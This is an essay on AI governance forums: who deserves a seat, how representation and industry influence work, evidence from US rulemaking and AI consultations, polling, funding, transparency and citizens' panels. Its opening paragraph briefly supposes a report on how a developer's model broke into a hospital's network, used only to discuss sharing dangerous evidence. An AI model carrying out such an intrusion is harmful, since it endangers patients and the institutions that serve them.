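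Outsiders have more difficulty checking a company when the evidence is dangerous to share. To judge whether a developer is playing down a risk, they may need to read a report on how its model broke into a hospital's network. Every additional reader might leak the report, and a small charity may not have a secure computer to keep it on. This is a persuasive reason to restrict the report to a few people, but a forum can still let everyone work on the rules, because a clause that requires companies to report such break-ins within three days doesn't help anyone commit one.

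### Who counts as affected?

The arguments from knowledge and self-interest justify a seat only for someone who is likely to improve the rule. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, start instead from what philosophers call the all-affected principle. It holds, roughly, that a decision is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a say in it, directly or indirectly, on equal terms. Under this principle, a warehouse worker monitored by an AI system has a claim to a say even if she tells the drafters nothing new. She also has a claim to help choose the goals of AI governance, not just to comment on goals that others chose.

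Wider membership is attractive in principle but hard to carry out, because no forum could seat every missing group. Tammy Mackenzie, writing in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, lists groups that are missing from AI policy conferences, including immigrants, prisoners, young people, temporary foreign workers, small businesses, police forces and the military. She also asks who speaks for other mammals and for fish.

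Adding seats would not solve the problem, because who is affected depends partly on what the forum decides. If drafters are choosing between a rule on hiring software and a rule on medical software, the choice affects both jobseekers and patients, although the final rule may mention only one group. Following this reasoning, the political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle that everyone affected should have a say, taken strictly, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

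A narrower principle gives a say only to those who must follow a rule. For AI this would mostly favour developers, who must carry out the tests and file the reports. The European Commission reasoned similarly when it held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow its Code. Giving more weight to people with more at stake is a more useful compromise. Someone who could lose her home because of an automated decision would then get more weight than someone who finds a chatbot annoying, though the organisers would still have to rank many harder cases.

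Most affected people cannot attend in person, so organisations speak for them, and most of those organisations are unelected. A housing charity may say it represents tenants even though no tenant has voted for its director. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) observes that every party can claim to represent people: governments because voters elect them, civil society groups because donors fund them, and companies because customers buy from them.

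Erman and Furendal distinguish two roles that people making such claims often confuse. A "democratic agent" decides on behalf of people who authorised it to, either in an election or through a body they elected. An "agent of democracy" has no such authority but makes decisions more open or accountable. Technology companies might become agents of democracy, but when they join talks on regulation they represent only themselves.

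The same test is difficult for charities to meet, although governments can give them authority. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. A housing charity without such a mandate can reasonably ask to present evidence and propose wording, but it has a weaker claim to cast a deciding vote on behalf of tenants. A union whose members elect its leaders has a stronger claim to vote, at least on behalf of those members.

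### Rivals and delay

An established company can gain from a rule that is expensive for everyone. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20 percent. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, explains that companies can win customers or charge more by raising their rivals' costs. It adds that advocacy groups can accidentally help them by persuading lawmakers that a new technology needs controls, which industry lobbyists then shape to suit their employers.

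If this danger is common, smaller developers need a seat while the group is still choosing thresholds and deadlines. But it may be less common than critics suppose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the technology industry has rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. In the study by Wei and colleagues, only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees worried more about weak rules or no rules. But they spoke in early 2024, more than two years before three frontier developers began planning their own standards body.

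Adding rivals, or anyone else, also slows discussion. If six people each speak for five minutes on each of 40 clauses, they need 20 hours. Twenty people need almost 67 hours. At one four-hour meeting a week, that takes 17 weeks instead of five. A developer that can sell its model in the meantime has no reason to mind the delay, and a rival that wants no rule at all may even cause it. A fixed deadline would help, as would letting people who agree choose one speaker.

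### When a seat only lends legitimacy

Some groups that might be given a seat oppose having one. If a union attends three meetings and changes nothing, the organiser can still announce that it consulted workers. The Carnegie Council article warns that inviting one party from each category can become a formality, and that a forum that cannot enforce its decisions may produce only talk. Governments and large companies can then make the real decisions somewhere more exclusive.

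A union that stays away from a forum may learn about a rule only after the drafters have finished. It can instead attend on certain conditions, such as receiving the draft a month in advance and getting a written reply to its proposals. It should also insist on the right to publish a dissent, because an organiser cannot easily claim the union's support if its objections appear beside the text.

### Comments and changes in US agency rules

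*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of who influences US agencies, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules and other commenters did not, which supports the worry about industry influence. Businesses' influence also grew with their share of the comments, so more comments from other groups might have weakened it. But the rules that attract mainly businesses may also be the ones on which agencies have least reason to resist them. The study also does not show that industry had captured the agencies, since some of the businesses may have pointed out real mistakes.

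Other research is more mixed. Tran and colleagues note in their review of the field that earlier studies had found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians often credited significant policy changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, even though businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. Both findings may be correct. A historian of a famous reform would notice a protest movement, but probably not the trade association that later rewrote a definition in an agency rule.

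Many of the changes that commenters win are minor. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at US rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made a change more than half the time when a comment asked for clearer language, but significantly less often when it was about substance. Getting "promptly" changed to "within ten days" is useful to a charity, but a simple count of changes gives it the same weight as winning a ban.

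In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) tried to solve this problem by dividing rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor. They used a language model to match 70,075 comments on 36 US Environmental Protection Agency proceedings to the obligations each one discussed. They then checked samples of the model's work against human readers. Agency staff revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others.

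When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same proceeding, the difference became too uncertain to show that comments cause changes. The odds of a revision were 1.54 times as high for obligations that attracted more comments, but the plausible range ran from slightly lower odds (0.83) to almost three times as high (2.87). Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

Organisations did not clearly win bigger changes than individuals. Among 116 much-discussed obligations that the agency had revised, Fan and Yao found that organisations supplied most of the comments on 87 percent of the obligations with only editorial changes and 57 percent of those with substantive changes. They had to guess from comment titles whether an organisation or an individual had sent each comment, and the two groups tended to comment on different rules. Their main conclusion is that inequality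 arises earlier, when people need the time and skill to notice which of a rule's hundreds of obligations matters to them.

In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar says she found that agencies are especially responsive to comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A union, a small developer and a security laboratory that agreed on one reporting rule might therefore have more influence together than any of them would alone.

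Outsiders in AI rarely cooperate in this way. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from July to October 2026. The signatories included 1,386 employees of frontier companies, more than 200 supporters of independent evaluation, and 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from the Global Majority. All four called for independent oversight, but the organisers worked separately and relatively few people signed more than one.

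### Before the proposal appears

Private contact with officials may influence rules more than public comments do. In the United States, courts have pushed agencies to restrict or record private contacts after publishing a proposed rule, but similar limits do not apply while officials are still writing it. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) followed 133 interested parties through the early stages of 19 transport rules, using government documents and a telephone survey. She found that private conversations sometimes influenced the content of proposals, even after accounting for more public forms of participation. She also found some evidence that they helped to get rules withdrawn.

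These early conversations can be very one-sided. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the meetings regulators held before proposing the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. Financial institutions or their representatives took part in 93.1 percent of them, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Banks had a lot to explain about a rule on banking, but even a pensioners' group that sent an excellent comment afterwards was responding to a proposal the banks had already discussed in detail.

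### Studies of AI policy

Tran and colleagues have the largest recent collection of comments on US proposals about AI. They began with 13,698 comments but removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals. They also removed form letters, such as those from people in the animation industry who feared for their livelihoods. Their results therefore describe organisations much better than the public.

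Among the 2,664 remaining comments, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did in comments of equal length. This weakens the claim that outsiders have little technical knowledge, although a company's unpublished test results may be more useful than many references. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, perhaps because companies leave legal arguments to them.

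Outsiders were not always more neutral. More than half of the references that commenters made to their own work came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether this affected officials, because many of the proposals had not led to a rule.

Governments have also struggled to reach ordinary people. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations on AI in three countries.

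| Consultation | Comments | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 510, of which 447 were public | 36% individuals, 24% companies, 14% non-profits |
| United States, 2024 | 326 | 74% individuals, 9% companies, 5% non-profits |
| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | 58% academics, 25% private sector, 4% civil society |

The US consultation drew about one comment for every million residents. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments had advertised its consultation widely or shown much sign of responding to the comments. Officials could hardly treat 73 Colombian replies, three of them from civil society organisations, as the opinion of a country of more than 50 million people. A low number is not necessarily a failure, though, because a union can comment on behalf of thousands of workers.

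Wei and colleagues studied influence that leaves fewer written traces. They interviewed people from government, universities and civil society, but nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, followed by advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, which came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. Industry influence over academics came up in ten. The interviewer had shown them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of these answers. Interviews can reveal how a dinner with a legislator might influence a bill, but 17 are too few to establish how often this happens.

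The available counts mostly measure who gets access. In 2023, industry employed 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington. It also accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings about AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

Research on the Commission's expert groups, which advise its officials on policy, has a similar limit. It can show which organisations obtained places, but it usually examines the groups separately from public consultations and private meetings. It may therefore not show whether members influenced policy, or whether organisations without places persuaded officials in other ways.

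### Why influence is hard to measure

Groups often choose to take part where they expect to succeed. Suppose a trade association comments on ten rules that officials already plan to soften, while a residents' group comments on ten that officials are determined to keep. If officials soften six of the first ten and one of the second, the association appears six times as influential, even if nobody read the comments. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, raises this problem for its own results, because organisers may decide whether to launch a campaign based on its chances of success.

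Officials may also agree with a group before it speaks, and then quote its comment in the final rule as if it had persuaded them. But a comment may also persuade an official not to weaken a clause. The published text then stays the same, and a researcher who counts changes would record no influence.

Studies of public comments may miss the most successful lobbying, because it can stop a proposal before officials publish it. In August 2026 the Trump administration's plan for an AI regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang reportedly objected. Officials had not published a proposal, so nobody could comment on it.

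The US studies therefore give better evidence of unequal access than of its effects. They also cover agencies that must publish proposals and consider comments, while the organisers of AI summits and company-run bodies have no such duty. Companies might have more influence in those forums, but researchers have far fewer records to test this.

### What polls ask about AI rules

Many Americans are suspicious of rules that AI companies propose for themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey on 18 and 19 June that asked 1,690 US adults for their view of the industry's proposals. Forty-three percent chose the answer that began by calling them "primarily designed to benefit the companies", and 9 percent chose "primarily designed to protect the public". Another 15 percent thought the companies had both motives equally, and 33 percent were unsure or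 lacked the information to say.

Support for outside checks was much broader. In the same survey, 89 percent favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for those systems. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports an earlier Gallup survey in which 72 percent said independent experts should test AI systems, 48 percent said the government should, and 37 percent said each company should.

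People are less sure who should write the rules. In the Gallup survey, 54 percent chose the US government and 53 percent chose companies working together, so respondents could evidently give more than one answer. Opinion was more divided in a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The reported answers did not include independent experts, who had come first in Gallup's question about testing.

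Some poll questions mention a drawback of safety standards. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities of likely voters in both main parties preferred mandatory standards to a deregulatory approach. But a slowdown is abstract, and some respondents might answer differently if the question mentioned a medical product that would reach patients a year later.

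None of these results shows that people want a union, a charity or a small developer to have a seat. Someone can support independent testing and still want Congress alone to write the law. Many respondents also had little information. Verasight asked about a dispute between the government and Anthropic: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" In response, 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

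### Paying people to take part

Many small organisations can make little use of an invitation without funding. The 2021 Carnegie Council article put the number of voluntary governance schemes for technology at about 600, and said that working out which to join could be a full-time job. Mackenzie recommends making it easy for small businesses to get funding to attend policy conferences.

Such support need not cost much. If a charity's specialist worked two days a month on a forum at $600 a day and spent $5,000 a year on travel, her seat would cost $19,400 a year. Ten such seats would cost $194,000, less than 3 percent of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

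The source of the money matters more than the amount. The Carnegie Council article warns that charities, unions and academics may end up arguing for the same position if a developer funds them all. A government grant or a compulsory levy would be safer, provided that the organiser paid participants a fixed amount in advance, so that critics did not risk losing their next payment.

### Publishing drafts and giving reasons

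Publishing each draft with the comments on it takes little effort. But this would not reveal early private conversations, so the organiser should also publish the first outline and a list of the people the drafters met before writing it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone could limit industry influence. The list would at least help a union discover months sooner that only developers had met the drafters.

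Negotiators may fear that publication will stop them from exploring a compromise. A forum could publish the text after each round without revealing who suggested which sentence. It should also explain why it rejected important proposals. US agencies already have to consider and respond to significant comments, a legal duty that Levin (2025) traces through decades of court decisions.

That duty has not given all commenters equal influence. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* argues that the US process is both slow and biased. One cause may be that companies can use their comments to prepare for a lawsuit. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous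 comments and seemed to be "packing the record" for later litigation. Agencies often cite the comments they reject, to help them defend a rule in court.

An AI forum could get most of the benefit by limiting each comment to ten pages and briefly explaining each decision. For example, if it explained that it had kept a thirty-day deadline because small developers could not investigate in three days, a consumer group might propose a three-day deadline for large developers only.

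### Specialists with security clearance

Forums that handle dangerous information could admit a few independent specialists with government security clearance. These specialists would read the full test results and tell the wider group whether a proposed rule dealt with the problem the tests found, without describing how the attack worked. A consumer group would then not have to rely on the developer's own account, and only a few people would see the full results.

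The consumer group would have to trust the specialists instead, and the government would decide who received clearance. A government that disliked a specialist's advice might refuse to renew her clearance. To reduce this risk, the forum could set fixed terms, require officials to give the whole group a general reason for any refusal, and have civil society groups and smaller developers nominate candidates. The specialists should also be free to say publicly that they disagree with a decision, even when they cannot reveal the evidence.

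### Randomly chosen citizens' panels

A citizens' panel offers another answer to the complaint that nobody elected the charities. Organisers choose members by lottery, usually adjusting the selection so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and opposing campaigners, question them and then make recommendations. Unlike poll respondents, they have time to learn about the subject before they answer.

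Ireland used a Citizens' Assembly to consider abortion, one of its most divisive issues. The assembly had 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as chair. Over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, they heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and recommended a much more liberal law than the country had. Their recommendations went to a parliamentary committee and led to a referendum in May 2018, in which voters removed the constitutional ban by 66 percent to 34. The assembly was not the only cause of the change, since campaigners had worked for it for decades.

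A similar panel could help an AI forum with questions about values, such as whether an employer may let software reject job applicants without human review, or how much delay people would accept for safer models. It would be less suited to deciding how many days an evaluator needs with a model, and 99 people meeting for five weekends could not keep up with a standard that changes every few months. The organisers would greatly influence the panel by choosing its question and expert speakers, so a developer should not control either. To have an effect, the panel would need to meet before the drafters began, and the drafters would need to answer its recommendations in writing.
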